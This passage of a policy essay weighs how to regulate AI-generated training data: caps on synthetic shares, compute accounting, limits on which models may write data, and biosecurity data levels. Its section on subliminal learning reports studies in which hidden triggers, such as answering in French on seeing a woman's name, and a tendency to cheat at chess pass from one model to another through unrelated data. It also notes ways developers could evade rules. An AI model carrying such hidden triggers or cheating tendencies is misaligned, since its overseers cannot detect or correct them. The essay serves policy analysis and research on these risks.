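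Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on web text. But a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone at larger data budgets. Training on textbook chapters alone was notably worse than training on web text. A mixture with one third textbook chapters overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds textbook chapters did not.

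In a finer search, the best share for encyclopaedic rephrasing was around 30%. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% towards 30% as models and datasets grew. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in the smaller experiments. The figure of 30% is approximate because no shares between 20% and 50% were tested in this search.

These results also matter for a limit on compute. For a model of fixed size, training compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so a developer who needs a fifth of the tokens needs a fifth of the compute. If the result held for large models, a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could use rephrased text to match a run of 5 to 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP on web text alone, unless rephrased text were banned.

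More compute might not fully make up for the loss, either. Kang and colleagues fitted their results to the formula

loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants that depend on the data. As the model and dataset grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches *E*. Their estimate of *E* was higher for plain web text than for any of the mixtures.

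The effect would probably be smaller in practice. The "larger data budgets" run up to 8 trillion tokens, far more than the researchers trained on, so the reported speed-up depends on extrapolating from fitted curves. The benefits of AI-generated text also appeared weaker for larger models. The comparison was with unfiltered web text, which serious developers don't use. Some of the gain probably came from cleaning up bad pages, and a developer could get part of that gain by filtering.

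In a tougher comparison, Niklaus and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half original web text and half rephrased. Rephrasing good FineWeb pages as mathematical word problems raised the average score from 11.82 to 15.31. The best ordinary web dataset they tested, DCLM, scored 13.77, so the gain over it was less than half as large. The gain also depended heavily on format. Rewriting the same pages as condensed, textbook-like passages gave 11.81, which was no improvement, but a cap would treat the two formats alike.

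How much developers would lose therefore depends heavily on where the cap is set. On these results, they would lose almost nothing if rephrased web text were capped at one third, because using more would gain them little. At 10% they would lose some of the benefit, but the 5-to-10-fold speed-up doesn't show how much, because it applies to a mixture of one third. Neither study covers reasoning traces, where the loss could be much greater.

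Developers already use well over 10% AI-generated data. According to Niklaus and colleagues, several recent models used hundreds of billions of AI-generated tokens in pre-training. Their own free dataset of rephrased text, FinePhrase, has 486 billion. K2-Horizon's 22-trillion-token corpus includes roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens, or about 45%. If the other 12 trillion all counted as human, a 10% cap would allow only 1.3 trillion AI-generated tokens alongside them. The corpus would shrink by about 40% unless the team found more human text.

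### Whether generating data counts as training

An agreement that already limits training compute could restrict AI-generated data indirectly, by counting the compute that developers use to produce it. This is easy to estimate. To process one token, a model needs about 2 FLOP for each active parameter, meaning each parameter that it uses for that token. Training takes about three times as much, according to Epoch AI, because the developer also has to work out how to adjust the parameters. So

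compute for generation ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

A generator with 30 billion active parameters would need about 2 × (30 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP to write a trillion tokens. Rephrasing existing pages would take roughly twice that if the originals were as long as the new versions, since the model also has to process the originals.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should count the compute used to generate training data towards the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, even if they discard some of that data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines aren't binding on developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

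There are several exceptions. Developers need not count compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. On a plain reading, a company could exclude the compute used to generate a dataset by publishing it. Failed experiments in generating data don't count either if the developer discards the results, so some companies may be tempted to describe a rejected batch as a failed experiment. Developers also need not count the compute used to train a parent model for distillation. For the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters counts.

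The draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues has stricter limits but a narrower definition of training. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP. It defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, which includes reinforcement learning and so probably the attempts a model makes during it. The definition doesn't appear to include a finished model writing text for a later run.

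| Use of compute | Commission's guidelines, for the 10²⁵ threshold | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Counts | Counts |
| The model's attempts during reinforcement learning | Counts | Probably counts |
| Generating private training text in advance | Counts, including discarded text | Apparently does not count |
| Generating publicly accessible text | Need not count | Apparently does not count |

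The difference could decide whether a run is legal. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 billion parameters on the invented corpus of 15 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the treaty's limit. Suppose also that a generator with 30 billion active parameters produced the rephrased pages, the translations and the reasoning traces, and that the developer kept one reasoning trace in ten. The generator produced 3.5 trillion tokens in all, which took about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting this as the Commission does would bring the total to 1.11 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the treaty would prohibit the run.

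Closing this gap in the treaty would be sensible, but it would do little to limit rephrasing. Niklaus and colleagues found that increasing the generator's size beyond about a billion parameters brought no consistent benefit for most kinds of rephrasing. A generator of that size could write a trillion tokens using 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fraction of one percent of the treaty's limit. Counting the compute used for generation would have more effect on long reasoning traces from large models, especially when developers discard most of the traces.

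It would also be hard to catch developers who didn't report it. The largest cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored has the computing power of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster that size could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. At that rate, it could generate a trillion tokens with the 30-billion-parameter model in about six weeks. It would probably take longer in practice, because generating text tends to use chips less efficiently than training does. But a patient developer could still produce a lot of data without using a monitored data centre.

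The treaty offers another way to control this data, because runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty names data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, so its technical body could probably leave certain kinds of AI-generated data off the list without setting a percentage, though it would still need to define each kind.

### What developers already have to disclose

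The European Union and California both require developers to disclose information about their training data, but neither limits how much of that data can be AI-generated.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, published a mandatory template for the summary on 24 July 2025. The template is partly meant to support the enforcement of copyright and data protection law, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025) reports that the requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but that developers have until August 2027 for models already on the market at that time.

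Enforcement is just beginning. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) lists the summaries among the duties that the AI Office would start to enforce in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

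California's AB 2013, passed in 2024 and effective January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data online, including whether they used synthetic data generation. A developer could truthfully answer yes whether AI wrote 1% of the corpus or 45%.

A cap would need much more than this kind of disclosure. No one can recalculate the AI-generated share from a summary, and the summary usually appears after the developer has trained the model. It also relies on the developer's own account, and when a company generates its own text, a regulator has no vendor sales to check that account against.

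The draft treaty comes much closer, because it would require the developer's government to report all the training code and data before any run above 10²² FLOP, and would let inspectors examine the data under supervision. Inspectors would still need the developer's records to learn which documents a model had written, rephrased, translated or only selected. If these records included a token count for each category, inspectors could calculate the AI-generated share under any definition. Developers who generate their own data probably have most of these counts already, but they can only estimate how much AI text they collected from the web.

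## Does it matter which model generated the data?

A cap on the quantity of AI-generated text treats all such text alike, whether a small model cleaned up a web page or one of the world's strongest models worked through a proof. Scher suggests restricting which models may write training data, which would distinguish between these cases. That restriction is worthwhile only if the choice of generator affects what the student model learns. The choice hardly matters for rewritten web text, but it can matter a great deal for worked reasoning.

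### Four possible rules

A regulator could test generators for hazardous knowledge and publish a list of approved ones. This would make it harder for developers to pass that knowledge on, deliberately or by accident. The list would have to specify more than a model's name, because fine-tuning can give a model new abilities, and a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) changes what it writes.

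A ceiling on generators' capability is meant to stop the strongest models from helping to train even stronger ones. The number of parameters is the easiest thing to measure, but small models keep getting better, so a fixed limit on size would allow more capable generators every year. A limit on test scores would avoid this, though a developer could train a model to do badly on the test.

A ban on generators stronger than the student would aim to stop abilities from spreading from a few closely guarded models to many weaker ones. The ban would be awkward to apply because the student has no abilities to compare with the generator's before training. The regulator would have to rely on a forecast of how capable the student will become, which the developer would probably supply.

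A rule could forbid developers to train on the output of other developers' models. Some companies' terms of service already forbid customers to build competing models this way, and American companies have accused Chinese developers of doing this. As a safety measure, the rule would keep developers from copying abilities they could not produce themselves.

The table shows how these rules would treat some common practices, assuming a ceiling just below the strongest current models. An approved list could allow or prohibit any of these practices.

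| Practice | Ceiling on capability | Ban on generators stronger than the student | Ban on other developers' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing web pages with the developer's own small model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Turning the developer's strongest model into a cheaper, weaker one | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Using the strongest model to write data for a stronger successor | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
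| Training a weaker model on a rival's best answers | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A ban on stronger generators would therefore restrict cheap models and developers trying to catch up. It would not stop the leading developer from using each model to help build the next, which is what worries people who want to slow progress at the frontier. The ban on other developers' models is the one that would have affected K2-Horizon, since both generators of its mathematics solutions came from other companies.

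### How distillation works

Distillation means training a student on a generator's outputs so that it acquires some of the generator's abilities. It usually goes like this:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as mathematics problems.
2. The generator answers them one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random according to those probabilities.
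3. The developer may discard answers that are wrong or badly formatted.
4. The student reads each prompt and the answer so far, and computes its own probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss, which here measures how far those probabilities are from a target.

In the most informative version, the target is the generator's full set of probabilities. At each position,

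matching loss = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*)

where the sum runs over every token *v*, *p* is the generator's probability for that token and *q* is the student's. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the generator's. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, used a shortened form with only the generator's 32 likeliest tokens.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The generator gives Canberra a probability of 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The matching loss is about 0.89, and it would fall to 0.80 if the student's probabilities matched the generator's exactly. The student would also learn from the generator's probabilities that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

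The simpler method keeps only the token *y* that the generator picked:

sampled loss = −log *q*(*y*)

This comes to 0.69 if the generator picked Canberra, 1.20 if it picked Sydney and 1.61 if it picked Melbourne. Weighted by how often the generator picks each one, the average is again 0.89. So both methods push the student in the same direction on average. But a single sampled token carries much less information than the whole set of probabilities, so the student needs more data to learn the same thing.

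Whether a developer trains on a model's probabilities or on its sampled answers matters for enforcement. Developers can easily get probabilities from their own models or from open-weight ones (models whose parameters anyone can download), but a company that sells access to a model can withhold them and return only the text. A stored file of another model's probabilities is also clear evidence of distillation, whereas sampled answers look like any other text.

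### Rewriting needs only a small generator

A small model can rephrase text because the facts come from the original page. The best-known test comes from DatologyAI, a data-curation company whose method for rewriting web text is called BeyondWeb. In one experiment in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI Team, 2025), Llama models of three sizes rewrote 10 billion tokens of good web text. The team then trained one-billion-parameter student models on the rewritten text together with the originals.

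The students averaged 47.3% on 14 benchmarks when the rephraser had one billion parameters, 48.8% when it had three billion and 49.2% when it had eight billion. A student that read the original text twice scored 45.5%. Limiting rephrasers to three billion parameters would thus have preserved almost nine-tenths of the gain from the largest one, and limiting them to one billion would have preserved about half.

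The team also compared four rephrasers from different families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark score, at 59.6%, but the student trained on its data scored highest, at 49.9%. Phi-4 scored 66.6% and its student 49.5%. All four students scored within one percentage point of each other, so their order means little, but there is no sign that a more capable model writes better rephrasings.

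DatologyAI sells data curation, so it's useful that researchers elsewhere found much the same. Niklaus and colleagues crossed five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 with four sizes of student, using the prompt that turns web pages into mathematical word problems. For the largest student, with 6.2 billion parameters, the average scores were:

| Generator's parameters | Student's score out of 100 |
|---|---|
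| 270 million | 14.39 |
| 1 billion | 16.85 |
| 4 billion | 16.69 |
| 12 billion | 17.06 |
| 27 billion | 16.69 |

For the smallest student, with 500 million parameters, the one-billion-parameter generator was the best. The exception was a complicated prompt that required the generator to plan first and then rewrite the page in the original author's voice. With that prompt, increasing the generator's size from one billion to four billion parameters raised the score from 13.72 to 14.58.

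These training runs were short and the tests mostly covered general knowledge and reading, so a strong rephrasing model might help more on harder material. Still, a limit on the rephrasing model's size would have to be below about a billion parameters to make rephrasing much less effective, and models of that size run on an ordinary laptop. A regulator who wants to limit rephrasing would do better to limit the amount of rephrased data.

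But an exemption for rewriting would have to define rewriting. In another DatologyAI experiment, a Llama model with eight billion parameters continued web passages in the same style. A student trained on the passages and these continuations scored 46.2%, the same as one trained on twice as much human text. The team warns that Llama may have added knowledge from its own training. The continuations look like extensions of the supplied text, but they could contain anything Llama had learned in training. Inspectors could check for this only if the developer kept the original of every page.

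Even when a generator writes from its own knowledge, that knowledge may not be what helps the student model. Mixtral 8x7B wrote the textbooks, blog posts and stories in a collection called Cosmopedia. Student models trained with Cosmopedia scored 47.1%, while those trained with plain summaries of web pages, written by a much smaller model with eight billion parameters, scored 46.7%. Most of the benefit apparently came from packing information into fewer words.

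### Reasoning benefits from a strong one

A worked solution adds a method that the problem doesn't contain. A generator that can't find the method can't write it down, so its ability probably matters much more for writing solutions than for writing problems.

In the classic demonstration, from January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the fine-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, close to R1's own 79.8%. The same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

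This is a large difference for a method that uses little compute, and it suggests that a ban on strong generators would have made the smaller model much less capable. But the model still reached 47.0% without any of R1's solutions. A developer with enough compute could continue the reinforcement learning, so the ban would probably delay progress more than prevent it.

The subject of the data is not a reliable guide to its safety either. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning a weaker model on harmless outputs from stronger models can increase its hazardous capabilities. A rule based only on subject would allow such data, while a limit on the generator's capability could exclude it.

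So a ceiling makes most sense if it covers reasoning traces and exempts rephrased text. The regulator would then need to distinguish the two, but some formats combine them. For instance, the word-problem prompt that Niklaus and colleagues used asks the generator to rewrite a page as a problem and solve it.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a generator can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing everything except the numbers, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the lists, and the copy came to prefer owls too.

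*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a good explanation. A steering vector is a list of values that shifts a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the model's internal activity. An instruction to love cats affects the generator much as a steering vector would, and it also slightly changes which numbers the generator writes. A student that began as a copy of the generator can imitate those numbers by learning roughly the same vector, which also makes the student fond of cats. When the researchers removed the vector from the generator while it was writing, the students picked up almost none of the trait.

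The explanation also accounts for the effect's main limit, which is that the generator and student normally have to share a base model (the pre-trained model that developers fine-tune). Different models represent the same idea in different ways, so numbers linked to cats in one model have no particular link to cats in another. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of the owl preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

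Dubiński and colleagues tested whether abilities could pass between models in the same way as a harmless preference for owls. They started with a Qwen model that counted letters in a string of words correctly 27.3% of the time, and fine-tuned one copy to do it almost perfectly. That copy then answered 11,000 unrelated requests, and the researchers removed anything about letters or spelling. A second copy of the original model, trained on these answers, reached 44.1%, while a control trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. Training only the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate tokens to one another, raised the 44.1% figure to 59.8%.

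They also tested a skill that no model could have had before: predicting the output of a small neural network with random settings. The student accounted for 38% of the variation in that output, compared with 92% for the generator and 27% for a simple linear formula. The student learned the skill only when it was trained to match the generator's probabilities. When it was trained on sampled answers, it learned only the format.

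Behaviour with a hidden trigger also passed from generator to student. The researchers trained a generator to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on its number lists answered 23.5% of such prompts in French and none of the others. With sampled numbers, the student needed 50 times as many lists, and the rate of French answers peaked at 17.0%. In another test, students of a model that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

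There are good reasons to doubt that this happens much in ordinary training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, point out that most experiments use LoRA, a technique that takes less compute because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additions. When they trained all the parameters, the effect disappeared. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with LoRA. The effect also depends on the prompt. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time under the system prompt from its training, but only 12.9% without one, close to the original model's 8.9%.

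Pre-training adjusts all the parameters, so subliminal learning is probably a minor concern there. It is more plausible in later fine-tuning, where many developers use LoRA. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences transferred in eight further fine-tuning tasks, although the strength varied widely. In the summarisation task, a preference for whales almost always transferred, while one for giraffes never did. The paper also presents a method that identified and prevented the transfer without harming performance on the task.

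Regulators would need to do more than read the data. A rule on content would allow a list of numbers, because the list contains nothing else. A list of approved generators could also fail if it specified only the model and not the system prompt. In the original experiment, the generator and the student had identical parameters and differed only in the system prompt. Requiring the generator and student to have different base models would work better. When Dubiński and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron on the letter-counting Qwen's answers, Nemotron's accuracy stayed at about 9.5%, even though it could reach 80.9% with direct training. Banning data from other developers' models would instead push developers towards their own models, which are more likely to share a base model with the student.

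Using different base models for the generator and the trained model doesn't prevent every hidden effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes experiments with preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one marked. For each pair, the researchers measured how much a system prompt for some trait, such as flattery, increased a model's preference for the answer marked as better. Training on the pairs with large increases strengthened the trait in several different models. The model with the trait had only selected these pairs, so a rule about which models may write training data wouldn't apply. The paper's detection method recovered the hidden traits and almost always found none in randomly chosen pairs.

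None of these experiments shows that a model could learn a long laboratory procedure from lists of numbers, and the modest result with the random network suggests that this would be difficult. The more realistic worry is that a model could pick up a disposition, such as a tendency to cheat.

### Can a generator teach what it cannot do?

The case for an approved list rests on the argument by Hausenloy and colleagues that a model without a dangerous capability cannot write data that gives another model that capability. For facts, information theory supports them. If *X* is some hazardous fact and the generator's text is the student's only source on it, then

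*I*(*X*; student) ≤ *I*(*X*; generator)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. If a generator has never seen a particular gene sequence and cannot infer it, then its text reveals nothing about it, however much of that text the student reads.

The inequality assumes that the student has a single source, but students also train on human text. A student may learn a hazardous fact from that text and the skill to use it from a generator that lacks the fact. A student that learned chemistry from one approved generator and engineering from another might have a capability that neither generator has. Moreover, the inequality concerns only information, and many abilities, such as proving theorems, depend on working out the consequences of what one already knows.

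Reinforcement learning exposes the biggest gap, because the automatic check provides information that the generator doesn't have. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 2% of tries. If its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^*k*

which is 87% for 100 tries. A developer who keeps only the attempts that pass the check gets correct solutions to most of the problems from a generator that nearly always fails. A student trained on them might succeed on 10% of tries, and could then generate solutions to harder problems. The argument still holds if the success rate is exactly zero, but evaluators can rarely show that. They are much more likely to see a model fail 50 times and conclude that it can't do the task, when a 2% success rate would produce that result 36% of the time.

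An approved list would stop such a chain, because the new student would not be on the list. A ceiling would let the chain continue until the student passed the limit. A ban on generators stronger than the student would never apply, because in reinforcement learning the model learns from itself.

A chain of models can also hide where data came from. A developer could train a small model on a prohibited generator's answers, then use the small model to write data for the model it actually wants to train. The small model would pass a limit on generator size. A list of approved generators would exclude it only if approval covered each generator's own training data, and the training data of any models that produced it, as far back as the records go.

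Some generators are also outside the rules. Both of K2-Horizon's mathematics generators are open-weight models, so no regulator could withdraw them from people who already have copies. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still counts as having the capability, because the knowledge remains and a user with the parameters can often remove the refusals.

The argument is therefore most convincing for hazardous facts that are hard to test, such as details of virology. Checking an answer of this kind takes weeks of laboratory work, so a developer can't generate 100 attempts and keep the good ones. The argument is least convincing for mathematics and hacking, where a computer can check an attempt in seconds. An approved list could help keep specific biological knowledge out of models, but it would be a poor way to limit general capability.

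### A waiting period for the strongest models

A different kind of limit would restrict strong models only while they are new. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed one in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as part of an outline for AI legislation. He opposes a pause in AI development but wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

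*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Eli Lifland, 2026) quotes a proposal to bar developers from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models until a waiting period has passed. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Using the new model to write training data for a successor would clearly count as improving future models, so the rule would work like a list of permitted generators to which each much stronger model is added two or three months late.

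The wait would probably have little effect on training data. In the meantime, a developer could still use its previous model, which is only slightly weaker, and a far smaller model would be enough for rephrasing. The loss would be greatest for reasoning traces on problems that only the new model can solve. The wait would also give evaluators time to look for bad tendencies in a generator before a developer trained anything on its output.

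However, the proposal covers all AI research, not only data. Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, modelled the wider effect, generously assuming that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. In its model, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's latest model of AI takeoff and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months. The agreement between these estimates is weak evidence because both rely on the same group's modelling. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high, and supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

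Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and may lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). Gould and Bostock estimate that the resulting delay would be 37 days if the wait continued throughout. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) called the commitment grossly inadequate and compared it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

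The wording of the commitment, which Häggström quotes, is also open to interpretation. The 14 days start "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", so a developer following the same rule would have to decide when training ends. Developers save many intermediate versions of a model during training, and one from a week before the end may be nearly as good at generating data as the finished model. It is also unclear what counts as "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Testing a new way to generate data is plainly such research, but producing a trillion tokens with a method that already works might not be.

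## Which subjects could be kept out of training data?

Scher's remaining suggestion is to restrict the domains, or subjects, that training data may cover. Such a rule treats human and AI authors alike, so it doesn't require deciding what counts as AI-generated, but someone still has to choose the subjects and define their boundaries. Researchers have worked this out in most detail for biology. Computer code is harder to restrict because so much ordinary work depends on it. US secrecy rules for nuclear weapons design are a useful comparison.

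### Five levels for data on viruses

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on how much the data might help an AI model gain dangerous capabilities, such as designing a more transmissible version of a pandemic virus. Some developers of biological models already leave out viral data. But Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the paper's authors, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that these developers have no expert guidance and must guess what to exclude.

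The controls at each level add to those at the levels below.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Typical data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Genome sequences, protein structures | The provider logs downloads, limits their rate and records what users want the data for |
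| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Measurements of which hosts and tissues a virus can infect | Users prove their identity and log in with a hardware key |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that could infect humans spread, cause severe disease, escape immunity or resist treatment | Laboratory and animal studies that link these traits to particular variants | The provider approves each use, inside a secure computer system |
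| BDL-4 | What makes some variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Studies of those enhanced variants | The provider also screens users in advance |

Suppose a laboratory studies a new virus from bats. Its genome sequence belongs in BDL-1, and data on which other species it can infect might go in BDL-2. If the virus comes from a family that infects people, data on how its mutations affect immunity belongs in BDL-3. If that family could cause a human pandemic and some variants escape immunity better than any known natural strain, the data on those variants belongs in BDL-4.

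The higher levels mostly contain functional data, which records what a virus does as well as what its genes are. Bloomfield and colleagues rank this data higher because the complexity of cells and bodies makes it hard to predict a virus's behaviour from its genome alone. They acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viral variants will do. If models get much better at this, the levels would need revising, because BDL-1 data would be more dangerous than its controls were designed for.

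All four restricted levels cover only viruses. Data on dangerous bacteria and toxins would stay in BDL-0.

At BDL-3 and BDL-4, scientists would use the data inside a trusted research environment instead of receiving their own copy. Secure systems of this type already give researchers access to English health records. A scientist sends code to the system, which runs it on the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. A scientist could train a model inside the system, but could not take the parameters away if the training data was highly hazardous.

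This is the strictest and least proven part of the proposal. Existing systems of this kind have not handled large AI training runs, and one with enough chips would be expensive, so the paper suggests that Congress fund a shared platform. The BDL-3 controls also include confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data even from the system's administrators. But Bloomfield and colleagues say that keeping data hidden throughout a research project may be impossible.

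The levels control who can get the data, so an approved scientist could still train a model on material from BDL-4. They also do little to restrict written text, so a chatbot could still learn virology from published papers. Pannu told Axios that the concern is models trained on DNA, not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has proposed prohibiting developers from training models on the most dangerous research with both peaceful and harmful uses, which is closer to banning a subject.

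### Who would classify the data

Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities. The scientist leading a project would classify its data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the board. An institutional or regional committee would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying experiments. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

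This design responds to complaints about the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, whose committees control access to individual people's genetic data. Decisions can take months, scientists have called some of them arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. The board's rules would also bind everyone, whereas several US rules on risky biological research bind only institutions with government funding.

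Bloomfield and colleagues criticise another US policy as vague because it requires scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. But their own levels also depend on whether data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. They expect the board to turn these descriptions into objective definitions, which leaves much of the hardest work undone.

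The rules would apply only to new data. Jaime Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, argues that trying to remove published data would probably fail and could harm research and public health. Most of the data needed to train future biological models does not exist yet, so controls on new data could still be useful.

Viral databases already contain millions of sequences, so restricting new ones under BDL-1 would probably change little, except for newly discovered viruses. Few of the existing sequences come with detailed measurements of infectivity or immune escape, according to a National Academies report that Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia summarises in *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026). Controls at BDL-3 and BDL-4 could do more good because there is less public data to use instead.

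The National Academies drew a different conclusion from the same shortage. According to Turner, their report treats new datasets as an early sign of what models will soon be able to do, and favours investing in data and watching for worrying datasets rather than broadly restricting data.

### Would the controls have slowed the response to COVID-19?

In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), Turner raises the main objection to the levels. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how its spike protein attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using the data to choose vaccine candidates. Turner thinks much of this early research might have fallen under BDL-3 or even BDL-4.

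Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the COVID-19 outbreak would be, and the World Health Organization (WHO) did not declare a pandemic until March. Turner points out that a panel would have had to judge an uncertain threat in real time, perhaps before its first meeting. A two-month review, the sort of delay scientists complain of at the NIH, would have ended around when the WHO declared a pandemic.

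The guaranteed deadlines are meant to prevent such delays, but the proposal doesn't say how many days they would allow. Most biological data would also stay open under the proposal. The coronavirus genome would not have been fully open, because it would have belonged in BDL-1, but formal identity checks start only at BDL-2, so vaccine developers could probably have downloaded it the same day. Delays are a more serious problem for the functional studies.

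Approving vaccine companies and public health laboratories in advance would spare them the wait for an exemption. The exemption could also start automatically when a new virus infects people, and the board could decide later whether to end it. This would give Turner the fast mechanism that the post calls for. But nobody can recall data after its release, so an automatic exemption would make the data on that virus permanently public even if the outbreak fizzled out. Even so, the objection is a better argument for preparing the exemption before the controls begin than for leaving all functional data open in ordinary times.

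Sharing pathogen genomes matters between pandemics too. According to *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, the WHO considers it crucial for detecting epidemics, monitoring established diseases and tracking resistance to antimicrobial drugs. The levels would not affect data on resistant bacteria, but they would make routine sharing of viral genomes somewhat harder. The same article notes that some experts doubt whether leaving out pathogen data would limit dangerous capabilities much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

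### A limit on computer code

The possible 5% limit on code would allow 0.75 trillion tokens of code in a corpus of 15 trillion. Scher pairs this limit with a requirement that the finished model score below some threshold on tests of AI research ability.

Open models have used much more code than the limit would allow. Meta reported that code made up about 17% of the pre-training data for Llama 3, its 2024 model, or roughly 2.6 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. To meet the limit, Meta would have had to replace about 70% of that code with other text. For SmolLM3, a small open model from 2025, Hugging Face raised the share of code from 12% early in pre-training to 24% at the end. Companies now promote many models as coding agents, so newer models may well use more code.

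Still, 0.75 trillion tokens is a lot of code. In 2021 OpenAI trained Codex, the model behind the first version of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, on about 100 billion tokens, less than a seventh as much. A model that met the limit could probably still write short programs, explain code and fix simple errors, especially if the developer kept only the best examples. Because the limit is a percentage, a developer with a corpus of 40 trillion tokens could use 2 trillion tokens of code.

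The model would probably do worse on large software projects and uncommon programming languages. This would also affect people who aren't programmers, because AI agents write code to analyse data, search through files and operate other software. People who use models to find and repair security flaws would lose some of that help. Many developers also think that training on code improves a model's reasoning on other subjects. If they are right, the model would reason worse on those subjects too.

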